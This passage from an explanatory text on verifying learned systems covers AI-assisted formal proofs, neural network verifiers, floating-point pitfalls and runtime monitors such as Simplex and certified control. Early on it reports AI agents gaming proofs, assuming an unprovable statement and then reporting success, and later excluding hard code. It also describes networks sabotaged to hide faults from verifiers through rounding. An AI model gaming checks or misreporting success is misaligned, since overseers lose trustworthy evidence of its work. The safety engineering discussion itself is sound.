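Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem limits what the system may do but does not guarantee that it does anything. A frozen computer would satisfy it, just as a robot that never moves satisfies a rule against touching people. The two researchers therefore ran the system and saw that it produced output.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, estimates that AI agents cut the human effort of producing verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from one comparison, in which a junior developer needed about six weeks and the agents needed about six hours of supervision. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show that the programs exit without crashing for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled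 computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program could pass such a check and still produce wrong output, such as an image decoder that turns every picture black.

On the benchmark in *Vero* (2026), published in August, the best agent proved 87.3 percent of individual specifications but still often failed to finish a whole project. An agent that proves each specification independently at that rate would finish a project with 20 specifications only about 7 percent of the time.

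As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter more. Philipp's agents wrote a program for secure remote login in which two fields were in the wrong order. The program passed every proof because nobody had specified the order, and the fault appeared only when it exchanged messages with an independently written program. One agent also cheated when it could not prove a statement, by telling the prover to assume the statement and then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, agents excluded difficult code from the proof instead. People had to catch both tricks. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that even a mathematical proof checked in the language Lean needs some further tests if an AI wrote the code, partly because the checker itself can contain bugs, as Lean's did.

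Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, but Philipp's experience supports their conclusion. AI can help with specifications too. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that write formal specifications of existing system software for model checking, without human help. These specifications describe how the code works, so people can check them against it. But nobody can work out from existing code whether the warehouse robot should stop for a coat on a hook or how close it may come to a kneeling worker.

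AI-written proofs have also helped to correct one kind of world model, the mathematical description of a processor. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official description. People design processors to follow a written description, which isn't true of a wet floor. An AI agent can write the stopping proof and check the braking program against it, but engineers still have to measure how well the robot brakes on its customers' floors.

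## Proving properties of neural networks

A trained neural network is a formula, like the one for a robot's stopping distance, but it contains thousands or millions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Engineers can still try to prove things about it, usually that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) stays in a safe set Y. For a network that advises pilots, X might contain every encounter with another aircraft directly ahead, and Y every piece of advice except "clear of conflict".

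Many of the networks that researchers verify use a simple function, relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two neurons of this kind and two inputs, a and b, which both lie between 0 and 1:

f(a, b) = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. *Interval arithmetic* calculates the range of each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so the total is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, even though at least one of them outputs 0 for any given input.

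Splitting the problem into two cases gives the true maximum. If a is at least b, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. The limit of 1.5 therefore holds for every input.

Verifiers combine *bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. Bound propagation calculates limits on each layer's outputs from the limits on the layer before. If the final limits are too loose to prove the rule, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, for example by whether one neuron is on or off, and calculates new limits for each. The verifier continues until it proves every case safe, finds an input that breaks the rule, or runs out of time.

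Tighter bounds reduce the splitting. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. If we replace both neurons with their lines, the output is at most (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2, which equals 1 because a and b cancel. The best current verifiers use straight-line bounds like these. In deeper networks the bounds are rarely this tight, and the errors build up across layers.

Verification time can grow very fast with the size of the network, because each neuron that may be on or off can double the number of cases to check. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to turn any puzzle made of true-or-false conditions into a network that can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and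 no known method does that.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the ranges of a and b gives four boxes, and interval arithmetic bounds the output by 1 in each. This works well with a few inputs, but a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and halving each of their ranges once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, specialised tools handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It allows a neuron's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits the neuron into its on and off cases only after five repairs.

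They tried it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns. The prototype replaced a table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs were scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side. These are most of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

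| Situation | Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
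| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | Advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | Advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The first property took 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often determined the states of all the others.

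Reluplex refuted two of the properties, for different reasons. In the last row, it found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. This fault had also appeared in simulations, and retraining was meant to fix it. The property in the second row was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, which turned out to be acceptable.

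For comparison, an earlier test programme had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the 3/r rule would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2 in a million, at 95 percent confidence in the classical sense. A proof covers every input in its set, including rare ones. But none of these properties states that the two aircraft will miss each other. To show that, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the proven safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had worked out for ACAS X.

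### What verifiers could prove by 2026

These problems are now easy for the best verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 verifiers in an annual competition, presented in July 2026. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds. Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved the first property.

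The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 92 percent and no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The winner's results on some of the problem sets show where the limits are:

| Problem set | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 47 | 0 |
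| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A simplified object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers chosen as hard to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in this table, yet the tool solved all the VGG-16 problems. Difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on how many neurons can switch on or off within the input set. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably switches few neurons.

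The hard image classifiers are much smaller, and their developers had trained them to be easier to verify. The organisers picked the 60 problems after running α,β-CROWN on 60,000, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. It failed to finish 5 percent of the 60,000, and 18 of the 60 came from this unfinished group.

Two of the three traffic sign networks classified more than 95 percent of German test signs correctly. Even so, in 36 of the 45 problems, the winner found a small change to the image that changed a network's classification.

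A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produces it. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The vision transformer set is a poor test of whether a tool's proofs are correct, because its designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample. A tool that always answered "proved" would have done just as well. As a long-term goal, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as proof checkers already do for ordinary software.

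### Why perception is harder

Engineers can write the ACAS Xu properties as inequalities because they are about distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore start from an image with a known label and prove *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to this image alters the network's answer. A small change is often defined as one that alters each colour value by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

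For a picture with 3,072 colour values, each of which can take up to five levels, one such proof covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. They would all look the same to a person. If the pedestrian stood one pixel further to the left, the values along their outline could change by far more than the 2 levels allowed, and the proof would no longer apply. Proofs for 10,000 test images cover 10,000 such regions and nothing between them. The operational design domain (ODD) includes people in rain capes, but the proofs do not cover them if no test image shows one.

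Verification time rises quickly as the input region grows. Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five points for one ACAS Xu network. At one of these points, a proof took six seconds when the inputs could vary by 0.01 and four hours when they could vary by 0.1.

Some researchers use changes with a physical meaning. The 2026 competition included a set of problems for indoor robots that covers movements of the camera. The winning tool proved 93 of the set's 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels that far in 7 millionths of a second.

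A faster method bounds how sensitive the whole network is. Suppose that changing the input by a distance d can change the gap between two classes' scores by at most L × d. Then the answer cannot change within a distance ε of the image if the winning class leads every other by more than

L × ε

If L is 10 and the lead is 3, no change to the image smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer. This check takes milliseconds, and researchers have recently applied it to networks with billions of parameters (Murray, 2026, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*). It often fails to certify images that are robust, because L has to hold everywhere. Like the slower methods, it covers only the neighbourhood of each image.

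Local proofs can still strengthen a statistical claim. Suppose a network correctly classifies 10,000 independent images from normal use, and a verifier proves each answer robust to small changes in the image. The developers can then claim, with 95 percent confidence in the classical sense, that the network gets fewer than 3 in 10,000 images from the same source wrong, even counting those it could get wrong only after a small change. Without the proofs, the claim would cover only unaltered images. The proofs don't lower the bound of 3 in 10,000, which depends on the number of tests.

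### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Engineers can avoid defining objects in pixels by stating the requirement for the vehicle instead of the network. "The aircraft never strays more than 2 metres from the centre line" is exact, even though nobody can define a centre line in pixels. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to prove such statements. *Closed-loop verification* covers the whole cycle in which a camera takes an image, a network estimates the aircraft's position from it, a controller steers, and the aircraft's movement changes the next image.

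Take a simplified aircraft whose controller removes half of the estimated offset at each step. If the aircraft is y metres to the right of the line and the estimate is e metres too far to the right, the next offset is

y − (y + e)/2 = (y − e)/2

If the offset y and the estimation error e are both between −2 and 2 metres, the next offset is too. An aircraft that starts within 2 metres of the line therefore stays there as long as every estimate is correct to within 2 metres. Mitra and colleagues call this kind of condition a *perception contract*. A network verifier cannot prove the contract, because the contract relates each image to the aircraft's true position, which is not part of the network. Engineers have to check it against images with known positions. If the estimates from 3,000 independent images are all correct to within 2 metres, they can claim with 95 percent classical confidence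 that fewer than 1 in 1,000 estimates break the contract.

The aircraft can stay within bounds even if the network breaks the contract once. Some researchers therefore measure how often the network makes each size of error, and use a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Suppose that 1 estimate in 1,000 is 3 metres too far to the right and the others are perfect. One bad estimate moves a centred aircraft 1.5 metres to the left. A second one immediately after moves it to 2.25 metres left of centre, which is past the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that any two successive estimates are both bad is one in a million. But if low sun causes the errors, one bad estimate will probably follow another, and the chance could approach one in a thousand. Many of the surveyed methods treat each image separately, so they would not account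 for this correlation.

Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. For aircraft taxiing, researchers trained such a network to generate the camera's view given the aircraft's offset, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They then joined it to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of one per pixel, so ordinary verifiers can handle it. The 2026 competition included 60 problems based on this system, in which tools had to determine whether the steering stays close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60, proving 59 and refuting one. Where the steering does stay close, reachability analysis can follow the aircraft along the taxiway using the formula, with a margin for error, in place of the network.

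The resulting guarantee covers only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway at dusk, the proof does not apply to that scene. The researchers therefore measured how much of the range of plausible images their generator could produce. Other groups model the camera's geometry mathematically, but one such method took about an hour on artificial road scenes with up to 800 edges.

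Closed-loop proofs can also help engineers choose an operational design domain (ODD). For automated landing, researchers started with a wide range of lighting conditions and sun angles and narrowed it until the aircraft was safe under a contract that matched the data. The resulting range is more useful than a pass rate because operators can use it to decide when not to fly. The contract still depends on a fixed set of images, often simulated ones, and Mitra and colleagues warn that the assurances hold only within a narrow ODD.

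### Real numbers and floating point

Most of these proofs treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1, so the order of operations can change the result. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

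In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this to hide faults from verifiers. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes this sum, connected so that its output determines whether the network works properly. One version classified 98 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.1 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed faults that depended on the precision, as well as the hardest of those that depended on the order of addition.

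Those networks were sabotaged, and the danger seems much smaller for ordinary ones. Murray looked for false certificates from a program that itself made no rounding errors. For three normally trained image networks, he found none among the test images at the usual sizes of change. He found some for other images, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. He then altered the digit-reading network by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For an altered network that classifies colour photographs, at least 7.9 percent of certificates were false.

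Murray's own certifier calculates how large the rounding errors could be and requires the winning class to lead by that much more. This extra margin eliminated few certificates on most of his networks. Rounding can also break other properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that never decreases as its input grows in exact arithmetic, but sometimes does in its 32-bit version. A proof that a network's warning level never falls as an obstacle gets closer could therefore be false on the actual computer.

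Rounding also affects the verifiers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that Reluplex's results were therefore not fully guaranteed. Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample that fails only by a tiny rounding margin earns full points but does not overturn another tool's proof, so two tools can give opposite answers and both earn points. Engineers making a safety argument can avoid such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. They should also keep the precision and order of calculation fixed on the vehicle, especially if they did not train the network themselves.

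### A small proven network or a large tested one

Requiring proofs favours networks that are easy to analyse, which may be worse at their task. For example, two of the hard classifiers in the competition have the same design and sort small photographs into ten classes. One was trained to withstand changes of 2 in each colour value. It classifies 83.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. The other was trained to withstand changes of 8, and its figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

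Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot must choose between two networks. The small one finds five out of six people, and a verifier has proved that small pixel changes cannot make it lose any of the people it found in the test images. The large one has no such proof, but it found everyone in 10,000 independent test images, so its miss rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent classical confidence. The large network is clearly the better choice, because the small one misses one in six people even when the images are unchanged. The proof would matter more if someone might tamper with the images, but it still would not make up for so many misses.

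The proof is more useful for ACAS Xu, because the proven property is close to what safety requires. The network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. This rule describes a dangerous error in physical terms, and the proof rules the error out for every distance, angle and speed in a stated range. To show by testing that the error occurs less than once in a billion such encounters, engineers would need to test three billion encounters without a failure. A larger network might give better advice on average and still make this error in a case that no test covered.

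A proof about a small network is also easy to redo after retraining. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, a retrained network's test record restarts at zero, which could mean repeating years of operation. A verifier can recheck the ACAS Xu properties on a retrained network in minutes. Proofs about whole vehicles are harder to carry over, and Mitra and colleagues list transferring closed-loop proofs between versions of a network as an open question.

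Whether engineers can prove that a network avoids a dangerous error depends more on whether they can state that error in terms of the network's inputs than on the network's size. The warehouse robot could use a large network to measure the distance to the nearest person and a small one to choose a speed from that distance. Engineers could then prove that the small network never chooses a speed above a crawl when the measured distance is below 2 metres. They would still have to test how often the large network measures 5 metres when the person is 1 metre away.

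## Runtime monitors that limit what must be trusted

Engineers can add a runtime monitor that keeps a learned component's errors from causing harm, instead of proving that the component is safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential design for this, the *Simplex architecture*, in 2001. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. When necessary, a monitor switches control to a much simpler controller that can bring the machine to safety.

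Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose we have a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow one proven correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not change, add or delete them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

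A robot's commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. The monitor in a Simplex design only has to check whether the simple controller could still prevent an accident after the robot carries out the command.

### How the switch works

For the warehouse robot, the simple controller is the braking program, which needs 1.2 metres to stop the robot from its full speed of 1.5 metres per second. If a neural network proposes a new speed ten times a second, the robot travels up to 0.15 metres between proposals. The monitor therefore allows full speed only if the nearest obstacle is more than 1.35 metres away. Otherwise it switches to the braking program. At 0.5 metres per second the required distance is about 0.28 metres, so the robot can still approach a packing station slowly under the network's control.

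*Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) defines the *recovery region* as the set of situations from which the simple controller can always keep the robot safe. A robot that starts in this region never leaves it if both the permitted commands and the braking program keep it there. This argument holds for any network, however bad, so engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining.

Developers still need evidence for the distance sensor, the monitor, the braking program and the brakes. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple parts or make them run late. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies the idea to the general electronics standard IEC 61508. If the paper is right, a learned component with a sufficiently independent monitor can count as not safety-related, but the monitor must then meet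 the assurance level the learned component would otherwise have needed.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from service. It has a complex flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The complex controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

### Multiplying two failure rates

The argument about the recovery region assumes that the monitor always has the correct distance. Suppose instead that the network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one of those failures in 1,000. If the two are independent, the robot fails dangerously once in

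10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million hours

To support this rate, which the robot's maker wants to claim, testing the whole robot would take 30 million failure-free hours at 95 percent classical confidence. Testing the parts separately appears to need far less. By the 3/r rule, 30,000 failure-free hours would support the figure for the network, and the figure for the monitor would be supported if it caught all of 3,000 network failures.

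At one failure per 10,000 hours, 3,000 real failures would take 30 million hours to occur, so engineers save time only if they stage failures, for example by deleting people from the network's output. If they stage them in a clear, well-lit aisle, they will learn little about how the monitor performs in the conditions that make the network fail.

Suppose a tenth of the network's failures happen in fog from an open cold store, and the same fog stops the monitor's laser scanner from detecting people. The monitor then misses slightly more than one failure in ten, and the robot fails about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the rate given by the multiplication. If all the network's failures happen in that fog, the monitor prevents none of them.

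### Programs that fail together

Independence is doubtful even when the two parts have different designers. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* showed this with 27 programs, written separately by students at two universities, that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9 percent of the time.

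Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved both universities.

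Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small problem, and that redundant programs might still be useful. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, obtaining 48 working versions of the same program in three programming languages. Their results support Knight and Leveson's finding that versions do not fail independently, and also their view that redundancy might still be useful. Two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

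On average, a single version failed 387 times and a majority vote among three versions failed 131 times, about two thirds fewer. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about 0.3 times on average. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the number of failures by a factor of over 400.

Because some situations are hard for every program, engineers cannot simply multiply two programs' failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that they can still multiply a different pair of numbers:

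P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

Here p(A) is the probability that the complex part fails on a random demand, and p(B) is the probability that the simple part contains any fault that could cause a dangerous failure. Whether such a fault exists does not depend on the demand, so a hard demand does not make it more likely. The formula allows for the worst case, in which a faulty simple part fails whenever the complex part does.

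If p(A) is 1 in 10,000 and p(B) is 1 in 1,000, the bound is again one in ten million, but it has a different meaning. There is a 99.9 percent chance that the simple part always works, and a 0.1 percent chance that it gives no protection at all. Assessors must also allow for uncertainty about both numbers, and their doubts about the two may be related.

The formula suits a monitor that is simple enough to prove correct. It does not solve the fog problem, because a monitor whose scanner fails in fog has a dangerous fault. Littlewood and Rushby cite the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, as a warning. A poor algorithm for filtering sensor data caused the accident, and that software had no separately designed backup.

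### Why perception is hard to monitor

Simplex works best when the controller is the part most likely to fail, but Chow and colleagues argue that perception in a driverless car is more complicated and error-prone than control. To notice that a network has missed a pedestrian, a monitor needs another way to detect the pedestrian. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains that traditional monitors apply simple rules to quantities such as distance and speed, and that these rules are hard to apply to raw pixels.

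Chow and colleagues want a monitor to be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct), *honest* (intervening only when necessary), and *sound* (preventing accidents across a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a monitor with its own simplified perception cannot be all three. Suppose it brakes when at least 10 percent of laser points come from something close. A motorcycle may account for fewer points, so the monitor is not sound. If engineers lower the threshold enough to detect the motorcycle, the car will brake for snowflakes, so the monitor is not honest. Software that filters out the snow would help, but would probably make the monitor too complicated to verify.

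### Making the controller supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues propose a design called *certified control*, which avoids this by giving the difficult work to the untrusted controller. For each action, the controller must supply a *certificate* containing the proposed action and sensor readings that show it is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller cannot invent any. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than interpreting the whole scene.

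To drive straight ahead, the controller selects laser points from the lane in front and gives them to the monitor as a certificate. Each point is evidence that nothing blocks the line from the sensor to where the light was reflected. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, cover the lane's width and height, and leave no large gaps. The controller can use any method to remove snowflakes from the data. If it wrongly removes the points from a fallen branch, it leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

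Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when there was only confetti ahead and rejected them when the controller had filtered out the cables. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the part of the controller that produced the certificates.

Certified control also handles some shared causes of failure well. If fog shortens the laser's range too much, the controller has no distant points to supply, and the car stops. An ordinary monitor that looks for obstacles might treat the missing points as an empty road.

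The certificate's reliability still depends on the sensor and the chosen gap size. With the paper's setting, an obstacle up to 90 centimetres wide could fit between the points at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. The monitor can therefore rule out a car at that distance but not a motorcycle. It also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

Certificates for lane markings were less reliable because a line's meaning depends on social convention. A monitor checked whether the proposed lines were parallel and matched the camera image, but it rejected correct lines when the paint had faded.

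### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many other monitors look for signs that a network may be about to make a mistake. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds, using the example of a network that finds runways in camera images. The first checks whether conditions are within the ODD, the second whether the image resembles the training data, and the third whether the network is likely to be wrong about that image.

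An input's unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to whether a network will get it wrong, as Dario and colleagues point out. A network may cope well with a newly painted warehouse floor it has never seen, and still miss a person in an image that looks ordinary. In the SMIRK braking system, for example, the network that rejected unfamiliar objects also rejected many real pedestrians.

A certificate is evidence that the path is clear, but a familiar image is only indirect evidence that the network's output is correct. Engineers therefore have to measure how many of the network's failures a familiarity monitor catches. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example with 100,000 images and about 200 dangerous failures, of which the monitor catches 85. At 99.99 percent classical confidence, this result supports a detection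 rate of only 30 percent, far below that of a monitor that misses one failure in 1,000. At that 30 percent rate, the monitor reduces dangerous failures from 2 to 1.4 per 1,000 images.

Two detectors that look for different symptoms can catch more failures than one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, describes a pair in which one detects erratic movements and the other detects steady movements that make no progress on the task. Together they found 18 percent more failures than either did alone.

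### Synergistic Simplex

An earlier design called Perception Simplex adds a separate laser-based obstacle detector to a learned driving system. Its designers proved that the detector finds any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. An obstacle has to be taller to guarantee detection farther away, which limits how fast the car can safely go. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the detector finds, the car makes an emergency stop. But the detector doesn't know where the lanes are, so the car may also stop for something beside the road.

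*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets information pass in both directions between the learned system and the safety layer. The safety layer uses the lane markings detected by the learned system to tell which lane an obstacle is in. It makes the car brake for obstacles in its own lane but only ease off the throttle for those in the next lane. The safety layer also sends obstacle positions to the learned system, which can plan a new route. The car follows that route only if the safety layer verifies it, and otherwise brakes.

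They tested the lane information in a simulator, making the learned system miss a stationary obstacle in every run:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

If the two Simplex designs were equally good at completing routes, a difference this large would occur about 2 percent of the time. In a separate simulator, where the learned system could plan a new route around an obstacle in its own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions together.

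Ten runs without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26 percent at 95 percent classical confidence, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move, sensors do not fail and lane detection is correct. It still applies to vehicles moving away from the car, but it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

The proof also treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent if neither uses the other's output, which is much weaker than statistical independence. Both use the same cameras and laser, so fog could make both fail at once. Bansal and colleagues show that Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex when this happens. Suppose a lane error alone leads to a dangerous action 20 percent of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90 percent of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane error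 misleads the safety layer half of the time. When both functions fail, the chance of a dangerous action is 92 percent with no safety layer, 20 percent with Perception Simplex and 56 percent with Synergistic Simplex.

They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, as is one with faulty brakes. That is reasonable, but a manufacturer would need to measure how often the two functions fail together before accepting the extra risk.

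### Safety nets

If a network has few enough possible inputs, engineers can find all its errors before it goes into service. A *safety net* uses a table to store the correct answer for each input the network gets wrong. The system checks the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The horizontal version has 40 small networks and the vertical version has nine. The researchers ran every network on every point of its input grid and compared the answers with the original table:

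| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The network and its error table together give the right answer at every grid point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the table larger. Looking up an answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the aircraft needs one answer a second.

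The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with at least 4 GiB for a table-based ACAS X, but ACAS X covers far more situations. A plain table of the simplified systems' answers, at one byte per grid point, would take only about 2 and 35 MiB. A more compact format could reduce the vertical safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, a modest saving.

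The guarantee covers only the grid points, and in flight the system rounds each measurement to the nearest one. It ensures agreement with the original table even where that table gives bad advice, as Jeannin and colleagues found an ACAS X table did in some cases. The method can't work for a neural network that takes camera images, because nobody can list every possible image.

### False alarms and machines that cannot stop

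Suppose a monitor checks a car's neural network ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. It will stop the car needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 needless stops for each real failure. If one in 360 of those stops causes an accident, perhaps because the vehicle behind hits the car, the monitor will cause as many accidents as it could prevent.

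Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more failures. They can also require two alarms in a row, which delays braking by a tenth of a second and adds 0.15 metres to the warehouse robot's stopping distance. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much safety a monitor adds, how much danger it leaves and how much useful operation it prevents.

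Where stopping is safe, needless stops are expensive but not dangerous. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals, which turn red if the programs disagree. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and a disagreement disconnects the system. Disconnecting it is acceptable only because the crew have backup procedures for continuing the flight and landing.

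A car on a motorway is in between, since stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. Handing control to a human driver is not a reliable alternative, because people who supervise automation for long periods become less attentive.

A fallback controller for an aircraft therefore has to do much more than the robot's braking program. The 777's simpler controller has to keep the aircraft flying, and Sha trusts it partly because of more than 25 years of experience with the 747's control laws. A new type of drone has no such history, and if its fallback is to land on the nearest clear ground, it also needs a reliable way to tell whether anyone is standing there.

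## How aviation authorities treat learned components

Aviation authorities approve aircraft software by judging how its developers specified, wrote and checked it, without measuring its failure rate. An international committee wrote the main standard for this work, DO-178C, which the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept.

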